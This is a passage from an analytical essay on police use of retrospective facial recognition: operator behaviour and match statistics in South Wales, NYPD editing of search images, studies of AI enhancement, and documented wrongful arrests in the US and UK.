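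An investigator who looks at the faces again may defer to the operator, as people in the Maryland experiment deferred to a label. Skill at recognising faces may not prevent this. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants shifted their answers towards those of a fictional super-recogniser, regardless of their own ability.

### Running the search again

Operators had little confidence in the old algorithm. It could not filter by sex, so women sometimes appeared on the list for a male suspect, or the reverse. One man with unusual features turned up "all the time". A face that operators believed was the right one could be far down the list, in one case 197th out of 200.

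Operators started with a low minimum score, usually below the 0.55 used in the vans. When they found a promising face, they raised the minimum and ran the search again to see whether it came back. Several operators said they did this more than once, and became more confident each time the face reappeared.

A high score may be a good reason to take a candidate seriously, but the repeat searches gave the officers no new evidence. The software compared the same two photographs in the same way each time, so the score stayed the same. Anyone who saw in the first search that a candidate scored 0.62 could have predicted that the candidate would appear when the minimum was 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60, and disappear when it was 0.65.

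A search with another picture of the suspect, or with a different algorithm, could have provided some new evidence. When NEC supplied its new algorithm in October 2017, the unit used it to re-run some searches that had produced no match.

With the new algorithm, operators worked in the opposite direction. They started with a minimum similarity score of around 0.70, expecting to find a strong match straight away, and gradually lowered it if they didn't. This keeps the list shorter, which helps because experiments have found that reviewers make more errors with longer lists. But if the suspect isn't in the database, lowering the minimum brings up innocent people, beginning with the one with the highest score. An operator who expects a match and keeps lowering the minimum becomes increasingly likely to settle for one of them. Setting the lowest acceptable score before the search would reduce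 this risk, although the unit would then miss some suspects whose pictures were poor.

### What happened to 2,136 requests

The unit put each request into one of four categories:

| Result | Old algorithm, July–October 2017 | New algorithm, October 2017–March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator chose a match | 107 (17%) | 333 (22%) |
| Operator chose nobody | 95 (16%) | 136 (9%) |
| Too poor to search, but circulated to officers | 337 (55%) | 916 (60%) |
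| Too poor to search or circulate | 73 (12%) | 128 (8%) |
| Total requests | 612 | 1,524 |

The categories for the new algorithm add up to only 1,513, so 11 requests are unaccounted for.

About two-thirds of the pictures were too poor to search with either algorithm, often because officers had photographed a CCTV screen with a phone. The unit circulated most of these to officers, presumably in the hope that someone would recognise the person. So the force relied on officers' memories instead of the software for more than half of all requests.

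The second category consists of searches in which the operator chose nobody, rightly or wrongly. The evaluation describes these as matches that the system generated and operators "disconfirmed", which makes it sound as if operators had caught errors by the software.

When the software could search the picture, operators chose a match 53% of the time with the old algorithm and 71% with the new one. Davies and colleagues report 51% and 73%, a slightly larger improvement than their counts suggest. They think the improvement probably came from a better algorithm and better pictures. However, operators said the new algorithm seemed more sensitive to image quality, and it rejected a slightly larger share of the pictures. If it rejected more of the difficult ones, the remaining searches would have been easier. As in the vans, growing trust may also have made operators more willing to accept the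 software's suggestions.

These rates are far higher than the 2% of searches that produced a match or lead in the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's review. This may be partly because local thieves are likely to be in a force's own custody photographs, while the Scottish searches included a database of child abuse images. But reviewers who choose someone too readily would also produce a high rate.

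### The top of the list

From mid-February 2018, operators noted where each face they accepted had appeared on the list. The accepted face was first 60% of the time and in the top ten 90% of the time. Davies and colleagues found this reassuring, given concerns that operators would tire while looking through 200 faces. An operator short of time could check only the first ten faces and still find 90% of the matches.

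This would be a good reason to shorten the list if the matches were correct, but the figures only show which faces operators chose. An operator who expects to see a strong match immediately will tend to choose from the top, and one who starts with a minimum of 0.70 may never see the lower-ranked faces.

Later tests by the National Physical Laboratory provide better evidence about the ranking. According to South Wales Police and Gwent Police, a newer NEC algorithm put the right person first for every picture the laboratory submitted. The results suggested that operators might need to see only about ten faces, though the forces' current policy is to show them 50. But everyone in the test was in the database, and no operators took part.

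### The Cardiff burglaries

The unit could save investigators a lot of time. In September 2017, police were looking for one man over eight burglaries in three days in the same part of Cardiff. The detective on the case sent the unit some CCTV stills and received a possible match the same day. Officers arrested the man the next day.

The burglar was originally from the Swansea area, so officers in Cardiff were less likely to recognise him. He had left DNA on a window at one of the scenes, but the results would have taken three or four weeks. Davies and colleagues suggest that the quick arrest may have prevented further burglaries. This case involved the old algorithm, which operators didn't trust much.

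The DNA could also test the match independently, though the evaluation doesn't give the result. In another case, officers photographed an unidentified man who had died in suspicious circumstances. The unit found a match, and knowing who he was helped investigators understand his death.

### How many matches were wrong

By April 2018, the force was reporting more than 100 charges after searches by the unit. The evaluation also says that, by May, the system had generated 675 possible matches, over 350 of which had led to "charging decisions". It doesn't explain why there were so many more charging decisions than charges, though the decisions may include some not to charge someone.

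Even on the higher figure, almost half of the matches had not led to a charging decision. Some suspects may have been innocent. Others may have been guilty but not charged for lack of evidence, and some cases may still have been open. The operators often couldn't tell which, because investigators did not always tell them the outcome.

Without this information, nobody can calculate the unit's error rate, and the number of matches it made is compatible with very different ones. With the new algorithm, operators completed 469 searches and chose a match in 333. Here are two invented ways they could have reached that total:

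| | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with the suspect in the database | 350 | 250 |
| Right person chosen | 323 | 230 |
| Searches without the suspect in the database | 119 | 219 |
| Innocent person chosen | 10 | 103 |
| Total matches | 333 | 333 |
| Share of matches that are wrong | 3% | 31% |

The operators in the second column choose an innocent person from 47% of the lists that don't include the suspect. The students in the Australian passport experiment made the same mistake more often, about 55% of the time. Police operators may be much better than the students, but we can't confirm that from the unit's records.

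The chief constable told MPs that retrospective searches were producing 140 matches a month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police force claims facial recognition generating hundreds of leads*. That is about twice the monthly average in the winter of 2017–18.

In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the force said that its use of the technology had "never resulted in a wrongful arrest in South Wales". Even if that is true, investigators may have questioned innocent people without arresting them, or wasted time on wrong matches before ruling them out. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, rated retrospective searches "high" in its *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025), but the rating was for compliance with data protection law, not the accuracy of the matches.

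South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Standard Operating Procedure for the use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology (RFR)* (2025) now gives investigators clearer instructions. They must look for corroboration before they arrest anyone, and follow reasonable lines of enquiry even if these lead away from the person the search identified. The unit's manager must check the quality of comparisons, make sure staff record outcomes properly, and support annual audits.

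But the policy requires monthly figures only on how many images officers submitted, how many were suitable, and how many searches did or did not produce a match. To estimate how often its operators choose the wrong person, the force would also need investigators to report what they later learned about each match, including the ones they dropped.

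## Edited, substituted and poor-quality search images

About two-thirds of the pictures officers sent to the South Wales unit were too poor to search, and staff circulated most of those to colleagues instead. In New York, detectives sometimes edited a poor picture until the software could use it, or searched with a picture of someone else. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, described these practices in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019). She relied on police documents the centre had sued to obtain and on a talk by a detective from the city's facial recognition unit.

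In April 2017, a security camera filmed a man stealing beer from a CVS drugstore, but his face was partly hidden and heavily pixelated, and a search produced no useful candidates. A detective thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, found good photographs of Harrelson online and searched with those. Detectives picked a man from the candidate list who they believed was the thief, and officers eventually made an arrest for petty larceny. The unit also used a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for an assault in Brooklyn.

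The police department did not dispute Garvie's facts and said it was reviewing its procedures, according to Campus Safety's *NYPD Tampered with Facial Recognition Results, Researchers Say*.

### Lookalikes and sketches

A search with Harrelson's photograph returns people who look like Harrelson. It will find the thief only if the software also rates the thief as similar to Harrelson, and a detective's impression of a pixelated face is weak evidence that it will. Two people who each resemble the same actor may not look much like each other.

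The detectives compared the candidates with the thief's picture, not the actor's. But the software had already failed to find a match using that picture, and it can't have given a human reviewer much useful detail. The software had also chosen every candidate for looking like Harrelson, and the detective had noticed that the thief looked like him, so innocent candidates would have seemed to resemble the thief too. Garvie does not say whether the man they arrested was guilty.

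Some American police forces also searched with sketches based on a witness's description. Garvie found at least half a dozen that allowed it, and software companies including Amazon and Cognitec promoted the practice. She cites a 2013 experiment in which Cognitec's software searched 10,000 photographs and returned 200 candidates per search. The right person was on the list in 4.1% of searches with one type of sketch and 6.7% with another. A random selection of 200 photographs would have included the right person 2% of the time.

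Sketches did better in a 2014 test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. The best algorithm put the right person among its first 50 candidates about 27% of the time, from a database of 640,000. But the artists in that test drew each face while looking at a photograph of the person. The two tests used different software, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the information is lost before the artist starts to draw. The artist has to draw a jaw even if the witness doesn't remember its shape.

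Algorithms have improved since then, but they can't recover details that the witness never noticed, such as the shape of the jaw. The reviewer can't correct the mistake either, because they have only the sketch to compare with the candidates. Tom Markiewicz, a detective in the New York unit, said in 2018 that "sketches do not work". The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, also doubted that sketches would work, but still allowed officers to try them.

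### Edits that use what the camera recorded

Some edits change only how a picture presents the information in it. Cropping removes the background and leaves the face unchanged. Brightening a dark picture can reveal detail that the camera recorded in the shadows, but it can't restore areas recorded as solid black.

Roger Rodriguez, who led the creation of the New York unit and then joined the software company Vigilant Solutions, describes several more edits in Vigilant's *Facial Recognition – Art or Science?* (2016). Some phones save selfies as mirror images, which an analyst can flip back. Cash machines and some security cameras have fisheye lenses that stretch the face, so a search with an uncorrected image brings up people whose faces resemble the stretched shape. Software may also mistake nostrils for eyes when someone is looking up, so the analyst can mark the eyes by hand. An analyst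 can get any of these edits wrong, but a colleague who has the original image can repeat the steps and see what changed.

If police have several pictures of a suspect, they can average them into one image. Researchers averaged artificially pixelated photographs and asked people to compare the result with a good photograph. The participants were significantly more accurate than with a single poor image, and so were a phone app and a commercial recognition system, according to Biometric Update's *Academic researchers develop method for improving facial recognition accuracy*. The researchers suggest the method could help when several CCTV cameras have filmed a suspect. Averaging gives the reviewer more recorded information, provided every picture shows the same person.

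### Edits that add features

When only half of a suspect's face was visible, New York detectives sometimes mirrored it. They copied that half, flipped it and joined the two together, adding pixels to hide the join. This is a harder case because the added half comes from a real recording, although of the other side of the face. If the visible half has a scar, the edited face has two, and a crooked nose becomes symmetrical.

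Other edits added parts of different people's faces, which contain no information about the suspect. Detectives searched Google for a Black male model and pasted his lips onto the suspect to replace an open mouth with a closed one. They also replaced closed eyes with open ones from the internet, and used a Photoshop tool to create a left cheek and an entire chin. *Readings* (Harper's, 2019) lists more examples, including a "virtual probe" that combined a suspect's face with the hairline, forehead, eyebrows and nose of a man in a stock photograph.

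Rodriguez defends pasting open eyes onto probe images. He explains that the software uses the eyes to locate the rest of the face, and that a probe with closed eyes returns candidates with closed eyes. In his example, adding open eyes put the best candidate at the top of the list. He says the technique has returned matches "hundreds – if not thousands – of times", and that neither the colour of the eyes nor their exact position matters.

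This may be partly right. If the new eyes only help the software line up the face, the suspect's real nose, mouth and jaw could still determine the ranking. But the software can't distinguish the pasted eyes from the real features, so it measures both. Rodriguez also doesn't report how often the edit led to the wrong person. Researchers could test this by photographing people whose identities they know with their eyes closed, then searching before and after the edit, including in databases that don't contain the person.

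### Rebuilding a face in three dimensions

New York detectives also used software that rotates a face in an image so that it looks towards the camera. The software builds a three-dimensional model from the visible part of the face and fills in the rest using the proportions of an average face. The resulting image mixes recorded and invented features, with nothing to show which are which.

Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, measured how such tools affect accuracy. Using web photographs, mostly of celebrities, they gave two recognition systems, ArcFace and FaceNet, a picture of one person and a line-up of six faces. One of the six was another photograph of that person, and the other five were the most similar faces in the collection. A system succeeded if it ranked the right person first, which would happen 17% of the time by chance.

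| Edit to the line-up pictures | ArcFace correct | FaceNet correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| Three-dimensional rebuilding | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| Three-dimensional rebuilding, then AI restoration | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| Two-dimensional AI tool that turns the face forward | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| Two-dimensional tool, then AI restoration | 77.8% | 68.7% |

Every edit reduced accuracy. Norman and Farid edited the six pictures in the line-up, whereas police edit the probe, so the loss may be larger or smaller in a police search. In both cases, though, the main problem is that the software has to match an edited face with an unedited one.

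The paper also reports that accuracy rose to 92.8% when the researchers edited only the line-ups that another program predicted ArcFace would get wrong. Its detailed counts do not support such a large gain. Editing every line-up that ArcFace actually got wrong would have produced about 92.8%, but nobody in a real search knows which those are, and the program identified about half of them. In its final test on about 49,000 images, editing corrected 221 failures and caused 31 new ones, a net gain of about 0.4 percentage points.

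### Enhancement by AI

An AI enhancement tool uses patterns learned from large numbers of photographs to turn a blurred face into a sharp one. Many different faces look the same when blurred enough. The tool produces one that fits the blurred image, and that face may not belong to anyone involved in the crime.

The strongest result in favour of enhancement comes from *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025). Dubai Police funded the research and employ three of the five authors. The researchers damaged photographs of 3,000 people with blur, noise or heavy compression, then used an AI image generator to repair them. Recognition software matched 29.1% of the pictures to another photograph of the same person before the repair and 84.5% after it. Both averages include the undamaged originals, all of which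 the software matched. For one kind of blur, the rate rose from 4.8% to 90.5%.

There are reasons to doubt these figures. Every percentage in the breakdown by type of damage is a multiple of one twenty-first, which would be expected with 21 pictures of each type but extremely unlikely with 3,000. The "before" percentages also average 31.0%, not 29.1%. Ugail and colleagues acknowledge that real police images often have several kinds of damage at once. Norman and Farid, citing their own earlier work, say that making a face look better does not reliably make it easier for software to recognise.

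NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition* (2026) gives an example of enhancement making a search result worse. A search with the original CCTV picture found the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After an AI tool sharpened the picture, changing the apparent shape of the mouth and adding detail around the eyes, the right person was no longer on the candidate list. The guidance also warns that enhancement can give innocent people high scores, though one example does not show how often either problem occurs.

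Filling in a hidden part of the face is harder still. Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to remove the medical masks from photographs of 91 US senators, then used facial recognition software to compare the results with the senators' official portraits. At the loosest setting they tested, where the software would wrongly match one pair of strangers in 100, it failed to recognise 6–8% of the AI-unmasked faces. At the strictest, with one wrong match per million pairs, it failed to recognise 45–52%. With two ordinary photographs of the same person, it almost never failed at any setting.

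In a database of 16.5 million faces, a search with an error rate of one in a million could return about 16 strangers. A reviewer might therefore see a dozen or more innocent people, with only about an even chance that the suspect was among them. Cooper and Farid did not test how often the generated faces matched strangers, so the true number could be higher or lower.

The tools also produced a different result each time. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to unmask one senator 100 times, the similarity between the result and the official portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. By comparison, two ordinary photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of two different people scored 0.04. An analyst could keep generating faces and searching with them until one produced a promising candidate, even though none of the faces would add any information to what the camera had recorded.

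After a masked immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, people online used Grok to generate an unmasked image of the agent and ran a reverse image search on it. They wrongly identified the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune.

### Which picture the reviewer compares

Suppose a camera records a man with his eyes closed, and an analyst pastes in a pair of wide-set eyes. The software will then tend to rank men with wide-set eyes higher. A reviewer who compares the top candidate with the edited picture will see similar eyes and may count them as evidence of a match, even though the pasted eyes are not the suspect's. Garvie gives a similar example, in which the camera recorded only 60% of a face but the edited version produces a match with a 95% confidence score.

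Adding reviewers won't solve the problem of an edited search image if they all see the edited version. Rodriguez recommends that a group of no more than five colleagues check each match. They could all judge the faces carefully and independently and still be misled by the same edited eyes.

An edited picture can also make a reviewer reject the right person. After police arrested a suspect in the 2025 killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, some people online doubted that he was the right man because his mugshot did not resemble a widely shared surveillance picture. Cooper and Farid explain that the picture was an AI-enhanced version of a grainy original, and that AI had invented nearly all the facial features.

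The remedy is to search with the edited picture but compare the candidates with the original. The reviewer in the example would then see closed eyes and have to judge by the nose, mouth and jaw. The invented eyes would no longer count as evidence, but they would still have affected which candidates the search returned. If they kept the real suspect off the list, the reviewer's best option would be to reject every candidate.

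The original image may also be too poor to judge. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) tested people on faces with 5 to 30 pixels between the pupils, a measure researchers often use for facial resolution. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had clearly established the resolution below which human judgement becomes unreliable. Without such a limit, a force has little basis for telling reviewers when to give up on an image.

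Police may also make the task harder by requesting more candidates when the search image is poor. Rodriguez advises analysts to ask for 200 to 500 in these cases, because the right person is likely to be further down the list. That makes sense as a way of finding the suspect, but it means reviewers have to reject more lookalikes while working from a poor image.

Someone who has seen an enhanced face may find it hard not to imagine the same features in the blurred original. A force could avoid this by having one person edit the image and run the search, then giving the original and the candidates to a second person who has never seen the edited version. Garvie recommends that police treat a match as a lead only if two analysts independently reach the same conclusion, and that both use the original image.

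### Rules on editing

In 2019, Garvie wrote that American police had no rules on which pictures they could submit. Departments' own advice varied. The Los Angeles County sheriff's user guide told officers to use a photograph of a real person because sketches would have only "marginal success". A brochure from the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, suggested using sketches and sculpted busts.

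Professional guidance now covers image editing but leaves police departments considerable freedom. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (2024) states that editing may help with pictures that are dark, heavily compressed or taken from an angle, but may also make the search worse. Under the standard, analysts must keep an audit trail and base any decision about a candidate on the unedited picture. The standard is voluntary, so it binds a department only if the department or a lawmaker adopts it.

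The stated purpose of the ASTM standard is to maximise the chance that a search returns "a potential candidate". This is a poor measure of success, since a search can return many candidates even when the suspect isn't in the database. An edit is useful if it brings up the right person more often without making innocent people look like better matches.

NIST also does not rule out generative AI, but tells analysts to use it with "extreme caution" and to compare every candidate with the original image. Garvie would ban lookalikes, pasted features, and sketches in systems not designed for them. She also proposes minimum standards for resolution and for how much of the face is visible. Police would have to discard pictures that fell short rather than repair them with someone else's features. This would prevent some wrong leads but also some correct ones, and nobody has measured how many of each.

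### When "only a lead" is a good answer

Police who edit images argue that the result is only a lead. Rodriguez compares it to a call from a member of the public who recognises a suspect on the news. Officers can't arrest someone on the call alone, but they would be foolish to ignore it. If they can't use the picture, the investigation may be over. According to Campus Safety, many officers say facial recognition helps solve murders, rapes and subway attacks that would otherwise have gone cold.

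The New York unit's own figures don't show whether editing helped, because they don't separate edited pictures from ordinary ones. Between October 2011 and April 2017, the unit recorded 3,817 possible matches, which led to 2,878 arrests and 549 other identifications. Another 385 cases were pending, and the unit listed only 5 people as misidentified. These totals appear to support the argument, but an arrest does not prove that the match was right, and police may never learn about some of their mistakes.

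The argument is a good one if investigators then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance. Suppose an edited picture from a murder investigation produces 20 leads, only one of them correct. Fingerprints from the scene could clear the other 19 people, perhaps without their ever knowing that police had considered them. Checking 20 people would then be reasonable to find a murderer, but it is harder to justify when the crime is stealing beer.

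A witness who is asked whether the face looks right is judging the same resemblance as the software, so their agreement is weak confirmation of the match. Suppose the software returns 20 candidates, one of them the guilty man, and police put each in a separate line-up. If a witness picks the guilty man 70% of the time and an innocent lookalike 20% of the time, the line-ups would produce an average of 0.7 correct identifications and 3.8 wrong ones.

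Garvie found cases in which investigators did little more than this. New York officers put one man in a line-up solely because of a search result. In another case, they texted a witness a single photograph with the words "Is this the guy…?" and made an arrest when the witness said yes. Garvie's later report, *A Forensic Without the Science* (Center on Privacy & Technology, 2022), concludes that police have used matches as grounds for arrest despite promising not to, and that the software and the people using it can compound each other's mistakes. The report draws mainly on existing research and gives no error rate for police searches.

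Comparing an edited search to a phoned-in tip also overstates the search's value. A caller who recognises a neighbour on the news may know his walk, his clothes and where he was that night, and an officer can ask about all of these. When an analyst has added another person's chin to the image, the search offers only a resemblance, some of which the analyst created. Unless they know about the edit, an investigator can't allow for it and a defence lawyer can't challenge it. Public defenders in several American cities told Garvie that they rarely learned anything about the searches that had identified their clients.

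## Wrongful arrests after retrospective searches

The best-documented wrongful arrest after a facial recognition search is that of Robert Williams, a Black man from the suburbs of Detroit. At least nine people handled the match, the line-up or the warrant before officers handcuffed him in his driveway, and none of them stopped the case. Most of the detail comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan filed in federal court and which gives Williams's side. Detroit settled in 2024 without admitting liability, so the allegations never went to trial. But the complaint also quotes James Craig, the police chief at the time of the arrest, calling the detective's work "clearly sloppy".

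### From a shop camera to an arrest

On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He spent two minutes inside, mostly with his back to the cameras, which recorded his face only from above and shaded by a baseball cap. A salesperson talked to him in good light for about 25 seconds.

Detroit police did nothing with the case for five months. In March 2019, an investigator sent a dark, low-resolution still to the department's analysts, who passed it to the Michigan State Police. Detroit had no policy on facial recognition at the time, so there was no rule about when a picture was too poor to search.

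The state's software returned hundreds of candidates, and Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner, picked Williams. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her later testimony that she "loved" the growth pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips and cheeks. But according to the complaint, the face was barely visible in the picture used for the search.

The photograph that matched came from an expired driving licence. The state also had Williams's newer licence photograph, but it had not come up as a likely match. This was a warning sign because a match with only one of a man's two photographs is weaker evidence than a match with both, although a guilty man's photographs won't always both score highly. The report sent to Detroit left out the similarity score and the other candidates, but it stated in capital letters that the match was only a lead and not probable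 cause, the standard American police must meet to arrest someone.

Donald Bussa, the detective who took over in May, tried to hold a photo line-up with the shop's staff, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. In July he turned to a contractor who worked on theft prevention for the company. She had seen the thief only in the same video the police had. Another detective told her that facial recognition had already produced a match. With both detectives standing nearby, she compared six photographs with a still she had brought and chose Williams.

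Bussa wrote the warrant request that day. He reported a facial recognition "hit" and an identification, but did not mention that the woman who made the identification wasn't an eyewitness. A sergeant from the timekeeping office, with no investigative experience, approved the request because nobody from Bussa's own chain of command was in. The prosecutor's office and a magistrate then approved it without seeing the video.

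Officers arrested Williams on 9 January 2020. The department had stopped allowing facial recognition in non-violent theft cases more than three months earlier, but nobody had withdrawn the warrant. He spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still, he held it up to his face and asked whether they could tell it wasn't him. One of them conceded that "the computer must have gotten it wrong", according to an earlier ACLU complaint quoted in PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest. Craig credited a newly assigned detective, who had found the video unclear and alerted prosecutors, according to One News Page's *Detroit says 'shoddy' work led to arrest tied to technology*.

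Williams was driving home from work, outside Detroit, when the theft happened. Bussa also suspected the thief of stealing from other shops, and police had a number plate from those thefts that was not connected to Williams. Checking either his whereabouts or the plate could have raised doubts about the match without anyone having to compare faces.

### Why several checks repeated one mistake

All the evidence against Williams depended on his looking somewhat like a man in a blurry video, though the case looked fairly strong on paper. Facial recognition software and a trained examiner had picked him out, and a witness had identified him. But the examiner and the witness, a contractor, had both compared his photograph with the same poor footage. The supervisor, prosecutor and magistrate who approved the warrant relied on those comparisons.

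The contractor was comparing pictures, as the examiner had, so her task was hardly a line-up. But a facial recognition search also weakens the evidence from a line-up with a real eyewitness. Suppose police suspect a man because his phone was near the shop. If he is innocent, he probably doesn't look much like the thief, so a witness who picks him from six photographs gives the police new information. A suspect found by facial recognition is in the line-up because he looks like the thief, while the other five people usually fit only a general description. Even if he is innocent, he will probably be the closest match, and a witness who remembers the thief well may be especially likely to choose him.

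Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness mistakes, told the Washington Post that police may effectively "trick" a witness in this way, even without realising it. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the result a "rigged lineup".

A witness's pick is weaker evidence if an innocent suspect would look like the culprit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. If there was a 10% chance that the suspect was guilty before the line-up, a pick raises that chance to 47%. But if witnesses would pick an innocent suspect 60% of the time because he resembles the culprit, a pick raises it only to 13%.

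Adding more people to compare the faces has a similar weakness. Imagine 100 searches that each put forward an innocent person. Thirty of these people are such close lookalikes that any reviewer has a 90% chance of accepting them. The other 70 look different enough that the chance is only 5%. The first reviewer will accept about 31 of the 100. If all 100 had been equally hard to judge, two more reviewers with the same error rate would reduce the total to 3, but in this example 22 remain:

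| Innocent people still under suspicion | If all are equally hard to judge | If 30 are close lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| After one reviewer | 31 | 31 |
| After two reviewers | 9 | 24 |
| After three reviewers | 3 | 22 |

The first reviewer removes most of the easy mistakes, so nearly everyone left is a close lookalike who will fool the next reviewer for the same reason. The example also assumes that the reviewers don't influence each other. But the contractor in Detroit knew about the match before she looked, and volunteers in experiments have shifted their answers towards ones they had already seen. Extra reviewers may therefore achieve even less in practice.

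Evidence unrelated to faces would help more. If checking alibis and phone records cleared four out of five innocent people, regardless of how much they looked like the suspect, it would reduce the 22 to about 4.

### Evidence that police ignored or misread

Checking for corroborating evidence protects people from wrongful arrest only if police are willing to reject a match that the evidence contradicts. In 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery after a facial recognition search, although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another potential suspect. The Washington Post found no sign that police ever charged that man. Woodbridge paid Parks $300,000 in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing.

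In a St. Louis case, two men beat a security guard so badly that he had a brain injury, and he repeatedly told police that he remembered almost nothing. A detective ran a facial recognition search on a still from a blurry video, in which one attacker wore a hood and a surgical mask, and settled on Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four. Eight months after the attack, officers showed the guard six photographs. He put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man, then said he wasn't sure which of the two it was. A detective encouraged him to imagine them both in a stocking cap. The guard then chose Gatlin, and the detective said "Okay!" and had him sign the picture.

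Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024 after watching a recording of the line-up, and prosecutors dropped the case the next month. The recording became known only because an officer mentioned it while testifying. Without it, the court would have had a signed photograph and little evidence of how the police had obtained it.

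Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 for a robbery and carjacking the month before. She was eight months pregnant, and officers held her for 11 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. Prosecutors said they later dropped the charges because the victim did not appear in court, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The ACLU says her pregnancy was one of the visible differences that should have made police realize they had the wrong person. The department told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that it had introduced a policy with three independent sign-offs after the Williams case, but the policy did not prevent Woodruff's arrest.

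Even a correct match can lead police to the wrong person. In July 2024, Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, using a picture from a bank's security camera. The picture did show Vernau, but he was cashing his own cheque for $1,500, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau spent three days in jail. Police could have caught the mistake by checking the time of the transaction or Vernau's bank records, but not by comparing the faces more carefully.

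After a false facial recognition match, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, alleging that police there treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same fault behind wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida.

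### Arrests without other evidence

The Washington Post tried to find out how common such arrests were. It identified 75 American police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had looked for corroboration. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested at least one person without independent evidence linking that person to the crime, usually against their own rules. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

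About two-thirds of the 23 departments with usable records had arrested someone without corroborating a facial recognition match. The share of arrests that lacked corroboration could be different, because a department with one such arrest among hundreds counts the same as one that never looks for other evidence. The 23 departments may also be unusual, since most American forces keep few records of their searches, and those that keep good ones may be more careful. An arrest without corroboration isn't necessarily a mistake. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had made four, and one of the people they arrested pleaded guilty to theft.

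Some departments said officers can judge for themselves whether two photographs show the same person. Florence's local prosecutor said officers had to be free to use "common sense". In 2024, a Florence detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank when someone presented the cheque, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). His lawsuit alleges that the detective relied on the match alone, although department policy treated matches only as leads.

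### Two British arrests

Thames Valley Police also relied on officers' own judgement when they had Alvi Choudhury arrested in January 2026 for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, lived about 100 miles away in Southampton. A search of the Police National Database had matched his photograph with CCTV footage of the burglar. The photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

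Choudhury offered the arresting officers, who came from another force, evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day. They took him into custody anyway, where he spent almost 10 hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he told them the burglar looked about 18, had no beard, and had a bigger nose and lighter skin than he did. He also said the Thames Valley officers who came to interview him told him they had known he was the wrong man once they looked at the footage and his picture.

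The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. It said the investigating officers had made their own visual assessment after the match. If so, the human check that is supposed to catch such errors failed. Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, argues that the officers noticed only a broad resemblance between two Asian men. The database photograph was more than four years old, which may also have made the difference in age harder to see. But weighing the distance, Choudhury's lack of criminal convictions and his work meetings required no skill at comparing faces.

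In the other case, a member of the public reported a stalker to South Wales Police and supplied a picture. The software ranked a Black man 32nd on its list, with a score of 37.3%, and the operator reported him as a possible match. Officers arrested him, searched his home and car, and downloaded data from his devices. They also had immigration checks run on him, although he was British. About 13 hours later, his solicitor asked to see the picture and immediately recognised that it showed someone else. The force paid damages in November 2025. *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, published by One Pump Court, the chambers of one of his lawyers, describes 70% as a reasonable minimum score.

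The software performed reasonably well, giving an innocent man a low score and ranking 31 people above him. The operator could have rejected every candidate but chose him. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory suggested that a list of ten candidates might be enough, and the operator would not have seen him on a list that short. The settlement is hard to reconcile with the force's claim that facial recognition had never led it to make a wrongful arrest, unless the force made the claim before this case.

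The two British suspects and Williams all spent hours in custody before someone looked at the pictures again and quickly saw the mistake. Police could repeat the comparison before an arrest, ideally using an officer who doesn't know the software's result or the first reviewer's decision. This would catch obvious mismatches, but not close lookalikes.

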